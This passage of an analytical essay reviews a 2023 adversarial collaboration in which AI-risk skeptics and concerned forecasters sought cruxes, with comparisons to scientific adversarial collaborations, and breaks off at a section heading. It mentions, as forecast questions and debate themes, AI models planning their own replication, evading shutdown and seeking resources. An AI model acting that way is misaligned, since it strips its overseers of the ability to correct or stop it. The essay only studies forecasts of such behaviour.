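We can't work out how many hours would close the whole gap by extrapolating from the 8% that closed in 80 hours, because the result depends too much on arbitrary choices. Simple extrapolation gives 1,000 hours, but the answer is about 2,500 if we count only the skeptics' movement, and more than 4,000 if we use the groups' means instead of their medians.

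The study measured estimates only before and after a single amount of engagement. All the movement might have happened in the first two weeks, with the other six adding nothing, much as McCluskey remembered the 2022 discussions. Or people might need several hundred hours before a different way of thinking starts to feel natural, and then move quickly. Both possibilities are consistent with the 8% figure, but they imply opposite things about what another hundred hours would do.

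Comparing the two groups doesn't show how much the hours mattered either, because the groups differed in much else, including how unusual the spring's news seemed to them and how conscientious they were. The concerned group worked a median of 31 hours and its odds moved by a factor of 1.33, while the skeptics worked a median of 80 hours and their odds moved by a factor of 1.2.

On one question in the project, participants clearly gave different answers when they spent more time. FRI asked them how their estimates would change if, by 2030, AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, this was one of the developments that would have alarmed them most. When they spent about an hour, the median participant would have become less worried. Their answers after an hour ranged from a 6% to a 90% chance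 of catastrophe, so the median may not mean much.

Still, time can evidently matter a lot for a question that people have never considered, and a person's first hour on a question probably changes their view more than their hundredth. But everyone in the project had already considered the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics had argued about a very similar question for months in 2022, and several of the concerned participants worked on AI safety for a living.

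### Whether each side understood the other

FRI checked in two ways whether participants understood each other's views. In the calls, participants summarised the other person's view to that person, who corrected any mistakes immediately. At the end, FRI surveyed participants on each side's three best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers into themes and compared the lists.

The skeptics' own case had six themes:

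- Many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
- There is not enough evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people.
- Humans can probably solve the problems of alignment and control, meaning that they can build AI that wants what they want, or restrain it if it doesn't.
- 2100 is too soon.

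The concerned group summarised the skeptics' views in four themes: the many steps a catastrophe would require, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of empirical evidence, and humanity's record of controlling dangerous technologies. The summary left out the skeptics' themes about AI's motives and timing.

These omissions are interesting because Rosenberg and colleagues, in a later chapter, name timelines and dangerous goals as the two themes that seem to underlie the long-term disagreement. Some members of the concerned group did mention these themes. One called the delay in working AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point, and another allowed that an AI might see no point in killing everybody. The survey also asked for the best arguments, so someone could leave out one they understood well but thought was bad. But the omissions still matter for judging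 whether the two sides understood what divided them.

The skeptics did somewhat better. Their summary of the concerned case included the weakness of base rates for unprecedented events, fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, competitive pressure on developers, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Blake wrote some answers in the voice of an irritated opponent, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

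In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas the skeptics argued that many things have to go wrong for it to perish. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these views default-failure and default-success. Choosing one over the other can greatly change a person's estimate. Suppose four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding. The probability of catastrophe is about 6% if catastrophe requires all four, but about 94% if survival requires all four.

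The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to say that a good argument for worry is that we should take precautions even against unlikely disasters. Someone who thought the risk was small would defend caution this way, but most of the concerned group did not think it was small. The skeptics had therefore partly restated the case for worry in terms they could accept without changing their estimates.

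The lists match fairly well, which makes it hard to believe that the skeptics had simply never taken in the arguments. But the people who judged the match had also designed and run the study. They did not use what is sometimes called an ideological Turing test, in which outside judges try to tell genuine arguments from summaries written by opponents. There was also no survey at the start equivalent to the one at the end, so we can't tell whether understanding improved over the eight weeks. And because Rosenberg and colleagues compared groups, we don't know whether the people who understood the other side best also moved furthest. Checking this would be the most direct test of the explanation based on misunderstanding.

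FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but did not ask them during the project whether they thought the other side understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the mostly good ratings as a reason to doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, but participants could have been satisfied with a courteous opponent who misunderstood them.

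### The concerned group had less to absorb

FRI put much more effort into exposing the skeptics to the case for worry than into exposing the concerned participants to the case against it. Before the project, it asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could make this century the most important in history. Open Philanthropy staff recommended further reading. FRI also held three one-hour question sessions with experts on AI risk from Google DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy, and most of the skeptics attended.

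Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe a matching reading list compiled by skeptics for the concerned group, or sessions where that group could question someone such as an economist who doubts that AI will transform growth. The concerned participants encountered the skeptical case through the calls and the forum. They spent a median of 31 hours in total, which also had to cover their own forecasts.

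The project is a reasonable test of the complaint that superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments for AI risk. They read the literature, questioned its advocates and worked up to the paid limit, and as a group they barely moved. It is a much weaker test of the complaint that experts on AI risk spend too much time with people who share their views. The experts had less exposure to the opposing case, and every change among them was toward the other side. I would not make much of this, because many of those changes followed the news, but it is not what we would expect if exposure made no difference.

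FRI had understandable reasons for the imbalance. The complaint about the superforecasters was more prominent after the tournament, and Karnofsky's series has no obvious skeptical counterpart. Much of the skeptics' case was that long chains of theoretical reasoning seldom predict what happens, which can be stated in a paragraph. A long reading list could still have made that case more vivid, for instance with detailed histories of technologies that enthusiasts expected to transform everything.

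### Moderate evidence or strong evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues report evidence against the hypothesis that too little engagement explains the disagreement. They call this evidence moderate in the report's summary and in its chapter on engagement, but strong in its conclusion.

The 2023 adversarial collaboration is better described as moderate evidence against the idea that AI risk estimates barely move because people engage too little. Suppose someone who holds that view had put a 70% chance on such a project closing at least half the gap in log odds, while someone who rejects it had put the chance at 10%. The gap closed by much less than half. The first person had given that outcome a 30% chance and the second 90%, so it should cut the odds on the engagement explanation to a third of what they were. These numbers are made up, but a Bayes factor of about 3 is roughly what "moderate" should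 mean. Someone who had said in advance that closing the gap would take 1,000 hours would also have expected this failure, and has no reason to change their mind.

The design limits conclusions about even a few dozen hours of engagement. FRI did not assign the hours at random. It also had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the discussion from that of the spring's news. The news may have hidden an effect of the discussion, if GPT-4 raised skeptics' estimates while the discussion lowered them, or the reverse.

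Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration, which suits the result better than the 2024 report's reference to potential and pitfalls. Peer review can improve how researchers describe a finding, but it could not add participants or a comparison group to the 2023 study.

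The Forecasting Research Institute's data might at least allow a comparison, within each group, of participants' hours with how much their estimates moved. Its *adversarial-collab* package contains the code behind the report's figures and a file of participants' conditional forecasts on each crux, labelled by alias and group. The report also has an appendix on each participant's updates. A researcher would need the hours for each alias, but the report's main text gives only a range and two medians.

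Even with each participant's hours, the comparison would have little statistical power. It would have to be made within groups, because comparing people who worked 80 hours with people who worked 31 would also pick up nearly every other difference between the skeptics and the concerned participants. With eleven people, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A moderate effect of hours would probably go undetected, and a large correlation could still arise because open-minded people happened to enjoy the project and so worked longer.

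Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why the estimates barely moved. The participants started from different priors, and reading one another's comments gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. Neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to treat its estimates as evidence. If that is right, even a much longer discussion of the same kind would mostly repeat arguments both sides already knew. Many skeptics said that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would, and those can come only with time or new experiments.

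## Forecast questions resolving by 2030 as a substitute for 2100

The real demonstrations of dangerous abilities that many skeptics wanted to see could come long before 2100. Several years could also pass without one, which ought to reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore had participants look for cruxes, questions whose answers they would expect to change their estimate of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nearly all the cruxes had to resolve by 2030. If the stalemate came from having nothing to check for 77 years, questions like these should help, though Karger and colleagues had warned in 2022 that good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

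### How the participants looked for cruxes

Participants and FRI staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes on the fortnightly calls and in forum threads on subjects such as robotics and policy. Every two weeks, the staff turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, which made up the 33 quick forecasts.

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI could then calculate their estimate if the event didn't happen, because the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the original one. Riley, a concerned participant whose original estimate was 30%, gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did, which implies an estimate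 of about 33.8% if they didn't.

Four questions got about an hour each:

- Will METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade being shut down "in the wild"?
- Will AI cause two disasters by 2030, the second within three years of the first and on a scale about ten times larger?
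- Will the US government implement at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030?
- Will world output in some year up to 2070 exceed its previous peak by more than 15%?

The last of these obviously can't tell anybody much by 2030, and FRI left it out when it ranked the near-term cruxes.

Rosenberg and colleagues judge a crux by how much each possible outcome would change someone's mind, weighted by its probability. People who argue about AI often use "crux" for any event that would change their minds dramatically, however unlikely it is, but Rosenberg and colleagues call those events red flags. The two disasters would have raised the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median skeptic gave them only about a 0.2% chance, so the question was almost useless as a crux.

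These conditional forecasts also don't show whether participants thought the condition itself would change the risk. Someone could think heavy AI regulation helps and still be more worried in a world where the government had adopted it, because governments tend to act after something has gone wrong.

### What an answer is worth to one person

Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure of a crux's importance to one person its value of information (VOI). It is the amount by which the person expects the answer to improve their forecast of the larger question. They score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If a person moves from p to q, and q is the right probability, the expected gain in score is

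D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux. The value of information averages the gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

Someone who puts the risk at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of happening, and expect to move to 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. These estimates are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The gain is 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013.

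That number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compared it with the value of the best possible question, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. Knowing the answer would be worth 0.244 to this person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

This was fairly typical of the best crux each person found. The median concerned participant's most informative question was 5.3% as informative as an oracle, and the median skeptic's was 9.5% as informative. An oracle is a very demanding comparison, so these figures are more substantial than they sound. The person in the example has a one in five chance of losing three-quarters of their worry, and expects to move by 7.5 percentage points on average.

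No single question resolving by 2030 did that well for a whole group, because people within each group disagreed about which questions mattered. The question about world output did better, at 8.9% of an oracle for the median concerned participant, but it runs to 2070. The skeptics' best near-term question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. It was worth 1.15% of an oracle to the median skeptic. The concerned group's best was Riley's question about alignment researchers, at 2.43%. So both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would assume their trusted peers had seen surprising new evidence, rather than because they wanted to conform.

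Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030. Many participants saw little connection between this and catastrophe, and some pointed out that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s. Another was whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment.

FRI drew many random samples from each group to check how much these rankings depended on which eleven people it recruited. The concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top, but much of the remaining order was noise, especially among the skeptics.

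### What an answer would do to a disagreement

A question can matter a lot to one person without bringing two people together. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the effect on a pair with value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which the pair's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer. For estimates a and b, the disagreement is

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a).

That is what the first person would gain by switching to the second person's view if the second were right, plus the reverse. Then

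VOD = G now − [w × G if C happens + (1 − w) × G if C doesn't happen],

where w is a compromise between the pair's probabilities for the crux, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means that the pair should end up closer, and a negative value means that they should end up further apart.

FRI applied this to all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The METR question was the best near-term crux for 49 pairs, counting its quick and in-depth versions together, and no other question was best for more than seven. On the in-depth version, the median pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

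| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If no evaluator does | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which FRI combined into 22.2%. At that probability, the disagreement should shrink by 5.35% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the gap. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is closer to 1.0 point than to 1.2. This was the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks, and by either calculation it should leave about 95% of the gap in place.

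Even that small narrowing depends on whose probabilities we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7, the same as now. With Blake's 15%, it is about 20.9. If two people agree on how likely the crux is and would not swap places after the answer, the expected gap in points can't change, because each person's present estimate is already the weighted average of their two possible later ones. We expect Yael and Blake to converge only because they disagree about how likely an evaluator is to find anything.

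The narrowing would also come mostly from a "no". If nobody had found these abilities by 2030, after seven more years of progress, the median concerned participant would fall to about 23%. A "yes" divided the concerned group. Some saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others saw it as good news that the evaluators had caught it in time.

A "yes" would matter much more to the skeptics. Their median would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the concerned median would stay at 25%, so the ratio of the groups' odds would fall from 333 to 33. That would close about 40% of the gap on the logarithmic scale, compared with the 8% that closed during the project. (These are group medians, so they need not describe any actual pair.) The measure gives a "yes" little weight because the median skeptic saw only a 1% chance of it, against 25% for the median concerned participant. When FRI recalculated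 the question's value to the skeptics using the concerned group's probabilities, it was about 120 times as high as the skeptics expected. If the concerned group is right about AI, events will surprise the skeptics in a way that no discussion in 2023 could have.

Some answers would increase the disagreement between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about alignment researchers would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because the concerned participants would raise or lower their risk estimates in line with those researchers' views, while the median skeptic would not change theirs.

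### Why a consistent skeptic expects to stay put

Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or above. A consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If that average were higher, they would already have reason to raise their estimate today.

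Let r be the chance that X, the person's later estimate, is at least a, where a is any level higher than their current estimate p. X can't be negative, so its average is at least r × a. That average must equal p, so r can't exceed p/a. If p = 0.1% and a = 1%, the chance is at most 10%, and it reaches 10% only if the person is certain of ending at either exactly 1% or exactly 0%.

The bound doesn't depend on how long the person thinks or how good the discussion is. It also covers the chance of ever reaching 1%, since we can choose the later date to be the first time they reach it. By the same reasoning, a skeptic at 0.1% can't assign more than a 0.4% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 25%.

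A diligent, consistent skeptic's estimate would almost always move by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so a shift that small isn't evidence of laziness. FRI similarly argues that if one crux question could be expected to bring two people much closer together, they would already disagree less.

But the bound limits only how much a person can expect their own estimate to change. Critics of the tournament thought the skeptics were at 0.1% because they had not understood the case for worry. Someone with a badly informed estimate can consistently expect it to stay about the same, then be surprised by new evidence. An outsider who thinks the true risk is 20% should expect good evidence to raise the skeptic's estimate, whatever the skeptic expects. Because of the bound, we can't infer low effort from small updates, but whether the skeptics' starting estimates were any good remains an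 open question.

The bound also restricts relative changes less. A consistent person at 0.1% can have a one in three chance of ending at 0.2% and a two in three chance of ending at 0.05%. One skeptic in the 2023 study made a large relative move, from 0.4% to 1.1%, after considering how risky the period might be when AIs were gaining control but were not yet clearly superior. Based on that person's earlier estimate, the chance of getting that high was at most 36%. If the skeptics had been absorbing a lot of weighty new evidence, we would expect more moves of this size, in both directions. There were few, which suggests that the exchange contained little evidence they hadn't already counted, or that they gave the new evidence little weight.

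The concerned group has less of an excuse for barely moving. Someone at 25% could, without contradiction, expect up to a 79% chance of falling to 5% or below, provided that they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. Presumably nobody in the group expected anything like that, but they had far more room to move, and five of the eleven did not change their estimates at all.

### How the 2022 forecasts about AI turned out

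The other way to use near-term questions is to wait and see who was right. Both sides of the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to this and to three results on standard AI tests.

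| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, since faster progress in general would produce all four at once. The Bayes factor in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress is therefore probably much nearer to the ratio for a single question than to the product of all four ratios, which is about 65.

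Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The superforecasters were generally skeptical of claims about fast technological change, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. That may be why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. FRI also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

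It isn't obvious that the AI results should have changed anybody's estimate of catastrophe. In 2023, FRI asked participants how their estimates would change if an AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, a much harder task than winning an olympiad medal. The median skeptic would have put the risk at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% otherwise. The median concerned participant would have put it at 20% instead of about 24%. Both groups had thus said in advance that mathematical ability would tell them very little about whether AI would kill everyone.

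A more common problem with short-run questions is that one of the possible answers gives little evidence for either side. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. Vindicating a skeptic this way would take many uneventful years, and the 2030 questions allow only a few.

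### What forecasters did afterwards

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the eighth survey, the first to repeat a question from the initial survey.

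The superforecasters on the panel no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than the experts do. The median forecast in both groups is about an 80% chance that AGI will arrive by 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2037. In 2022, the superforecasters' date for the olympiad was five years later than the experts'.

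This may not mean that individual superforecasters changed their minds, because the panel and the tournament drew on different samples. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows named forecasters for this reason. It shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved slightly earlier again. People evidently revise their timelines in both directions when the evidence changes.

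Timelines are a poor substitute for estimates of catastrophe. In 2023, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of hundreds, because they disagreed about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. These dates may partly reflect different readings of the question, since one commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that serve them faithfully. A skeptic could bring their date for AGI forward by twenty years and leave their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 almost unchanged.

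It is unclear whether estimates of catastrophe moved along with the timelines. The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts when it closed in October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and FRI's 2025 comparison of accuracy and risk beliefs reports no newer risk estimates from them. It is also unclear whether FRI has asked the 22 people from 2023 again.

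Most of their cruxes have a deadline of 2030, and only a "yes" can be settled sooner. Several also need a ruling from a panel of experts. One that anybody can follow is whether an AI will forecast better than the median of ten superforecasters on a set of 100 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI systems as close to the combined forecast of Metaculus users in May 2026, but still far behind the site's professional forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* also has the professionals ahead of individual bots, and is skeptical of published claims of parity because the researchers tested their systems on questions whose answers were already known. The crux may not matter much, since a "yes" would have raised the median skeptic's estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

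FRI has kept asking conditional questions. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which FRI helped METR ask eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. If FRI went back to the 22 as the cruxes resolve, it could check whether the skeptics who said they would go to 1% actually do. It couldn't do this with a new sample, because the check relies on each person's conditional forecasts from 2023, which FRI has on file.

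## Adversarial collaborations between scientists

Scientists with rival theories have already tried something like the check that FRI could make on its 22 participants. They agree beforehand what a result would mean, collect the data and see whether anyone changes their mind. Their projects also have much of what the AI exchanges lacked. Some last for years, the participants have built careers on their theories, and data can arrive within months.

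Even so, Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who gave adversarial collaboration its name, didn't expect it to convert many people. In his February 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he said that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". He had first noticed this about forty years earlier, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he expected, and within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when she tested his theory.

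Kahneman thought that scientists who accepted a test and then explained away its result did so in good faith. Before an experiment, a theorist reasons forward from the theory and can't easily find the extra assumption that would reconcile it with an unfavorable result, so they provisionally accept the test. Once they know the result, they can work backward to that assumption.

Refining a theory can therefore hide a failure to update. Suppose a theorist gives their own theory an 80% chance of being right and a rival theory 20%. Of the 80 points, 60 belong to the theory in its usual form and 20 to versions with an extra assumption. An experiment then produces a result that the usual form rules out, but that the other versions and the rival theory all predicted with certainty. That leaves 20 points on each side, so the theorist's confidence should fall from 80% to 50%, a Bayes factor of 4 against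 the theory. But a theorist who now feels that the extra assumption was always part of the theory will stay at 80%, and can sincerely say that they have learned something and refined their view.

### What participants reported

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars about their experience of adversarial collaboration. In spring 2022 they searched Google Scholar for adversarial collaborations that had published new empirical findings. They added some that were recommended to them, two that were almost finished, and one whose members had given up on a joint paper and published separately. They wrote to all 87 people involved in the 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects replied. Most filled out a survey and the others gave interviews. Three had served as arbiters, the neutral third parties who settle disputes between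 the two sides.

One question was whether either side had shifted its priors by the end, and why. Isch and colleagues classified ten of the 29 respondents' answers (about 34%) as reporting a change, seven (24%) as reporting none, and twelve (41%) as saying it was complicated.

People who reported no change usually said that the evidence had supported their original hypothesis or that the results were inconclusive. Some who said the answer was complicated had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Another rejected the question, saying that scientists' priors "are not relevant for science". One of the clearest reports of a change came from a scholar whose team discovered that its own analytical decision had partly caused its drastic disagreement with an existing model.

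The reported changes were suspiciously one-sided. Respondents said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their adversary had moved toward them, and five complained that the adversary had not moved enough. None said that the results fitted the opponent's view better. Scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, but that would have to explain why no respondent reported losing. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

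The 34% may overstate how many people changed their own minds. Because the question was about "either of you", a respondent could answer yes even if only the opponent had changed position. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, and people who have spent years on a joint paper have some reason to describe it as worthwhile. Clark and Tetlock also had a stake in the method because they had co-authored one of the collaborations on the list.

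However, self-reports can also miss real changes. The projects went back as far as 1988, and people forget how confident they used to be. They may also not notice small changes. In the 2023 study of AI risk, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates, about twice the share of scholars who reported a change, although the gap between the groups hardly narrowed. If the scholars had written down probabilities before and after their projects, many of the complicated answers might have been small updates. Isch and colleagues recommend surveying participants at both points in future.

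### Four years on working memory

*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023) describes a four-year adversarial collaboration on working memory, the small amount of information that people keep in mind while they think or act. Logie led the project, and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded it. Its three teams disagreed about what happens when someone has to remember one thing while working on another. As far as its members knew, it was the first adversarial collaboration in experimental cognitive psychology to last several years.

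Logie's team in Edinburgh thought that separate parts of the mind handle the two tasks, so the tasks need not interfere unless one exceeds the person's capacity. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos in Switzerland thought that people switch a limited supply of attention between the tasks, so memories fade while attention is elsewhere. Nelson Cowan in Missouri thought that working memory consists of activated long-term memories and a narrow focus of attention, which the two tasks have to share.

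The teams spent the first six months agreeing on a basic experimental method and how to work together. For each of the 15 main experiments, they agreed on the design, procedure and analysis in advance and posted them on a public website with each team's predictions. They bought identical equipment, and two of the laboratories ran each experiment independently. This removed a common excuse for rejecting a rival's data, and the two laboratories' results hardly differed.

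In one experiment, participants memorised a string of as many letters as they could normally recall, spent ten seconds checking sums such as 7 + 4 = 12, and then recalled the letters. In some conditions they also kept repeating an irrelevant word, which disrupts silent rehearsal.

| | Effect of doing both tasks | Effect of repeating a word |
|---|---|---|
| Barrouillet and Camos predicted | Large, on memory and arithmetic | Large, on memory and arithmetic |
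| Cowan's team predicted | Large | Present with one task, absent with both |
| Logie's team predicted | Small on memory, none on arithmetic | Large on memory, especially with both tasks; none on arithmetic |
| Result | Clear on memory, none on arithmetic | Clear on memory, about the same with one task or both; none on arithmetic |

Logie's team came closest on arithmetic, but no team predicted the whole pattern in this or any of the other 14 experiments. Afterwards, all three teams could explain this experiment's results in their own terms. One explanation had some independent support, because participants reported that when conditions got harder, they tended to recall the answers to sums from memory instead of counting. Their steady arithmetic scores may therefore have hidden a change in how they did the task.

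None of the teams gave up its theory, but according to Logie, all three modified their assumptions and the theories became more alike. Cowan accepted that people may store a little specialised information outside the focus of attention. Barrouillet and Camos added separate stores for sounds, for visual and spatial information, and for movements. Logie concluded that some of the dispute came from explaining different things, since Cowan was mostly interested in the overall capacity of working memory and Logie in the components that produce it. The concessions he lists from the other two teams both bring them closer to his own theory, and many of the survey's respondents also remembered the other side moving toward their view.

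But members of the other teams endorsed a similar conclusion. In *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (2020), Cowan, Belletier and colleagues from all three teams argued that an adversarial collaboration will not usually make senior researchers adopt their opponents' views, but will push them toward more similar versions of their own, because everyone has to account for the same growing body of evidence.

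It is hard to say how much closer they came. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a 2024 review by theorists who share much of Logie's approach, still described Cowan's theory as a contrasting one with no specialised short-term stores. This may be compatible with what Cowan conceded, if he thinks the extra storage happens in activated long-term memory, but his rivals evidently still see a real difference. Shared data did not settle every other question either. Logie cites a meta-analysis from the project which found that older people lose little or no more than younger people by doing two tasks at once, if researchers match the difficulty to each person's ability. *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, by co-investigators with rival theories, matched the difficulty and found strong evidence that older people do lose more.

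The project bears on whether 1,000 hours of discussion might succeed where 80 failed. Five postdoctoral researchers ran the experiments and were in almost daily contact, so some members probably spent more than 1,000 hours on it. That was enough for them to understand and borrow from each other's theories, but not for any team to switch sides. We don't know whether the postdocs, who had less invested in the theories, changed their minds more than the professors. If they did, that would suggest that commitment to their theories, rather than a lack of time, kept the professors from changing their minds.

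### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists used the same approach to test two theories of consciousness on 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025). Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when networks, especially at the front of the brain, broadcast it widely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and locates it mainly toward the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand which results would count as failures, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

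Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for up to 1.5 seconds. The workspace theorists expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there recorded both bursts at the predicted times. The integrated information theorists expected lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony. Some of each theory's predictions held, and the neutral researchers declined to name a winner.

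ScienceAlert reported that Kahneman had advised the team early on not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they decisively favoured one theory. The theorists had promised to take unwelcome results seriously, but he predicted in his lecture that they would break that promise.

The public reactions mostly support his view, though they are weak evidence. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* describes integrated information theory as still the preferred framework of Christof Koch, one of the study's co-authors. Koch conceded a bet at the 2023 conference where the team presented its results, but he had bet that neuroscientists would work out within 25 years how consciousness arises, so conceding did not mean giving up his theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that proponents of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data.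 The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, who had reviewed the study unfavourably and has a theory of his own, had the impression that the challenges had not "done anything to the theories".

Nobody in these accounts reports their confidence before and after, so someone could have lost a good deal of confidence and still prefer the same theory. The proponents also had reasons not to change their minds much. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs because they could not easily test the mathematical core of either theory, and they acknowledged that theorists could revise those claims and keep the core. Critics of the study told the New York Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions. If so, a successful prediction would have been weak evidence for either theory, though a failed one could still count against it.

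### Theorists and forecasters

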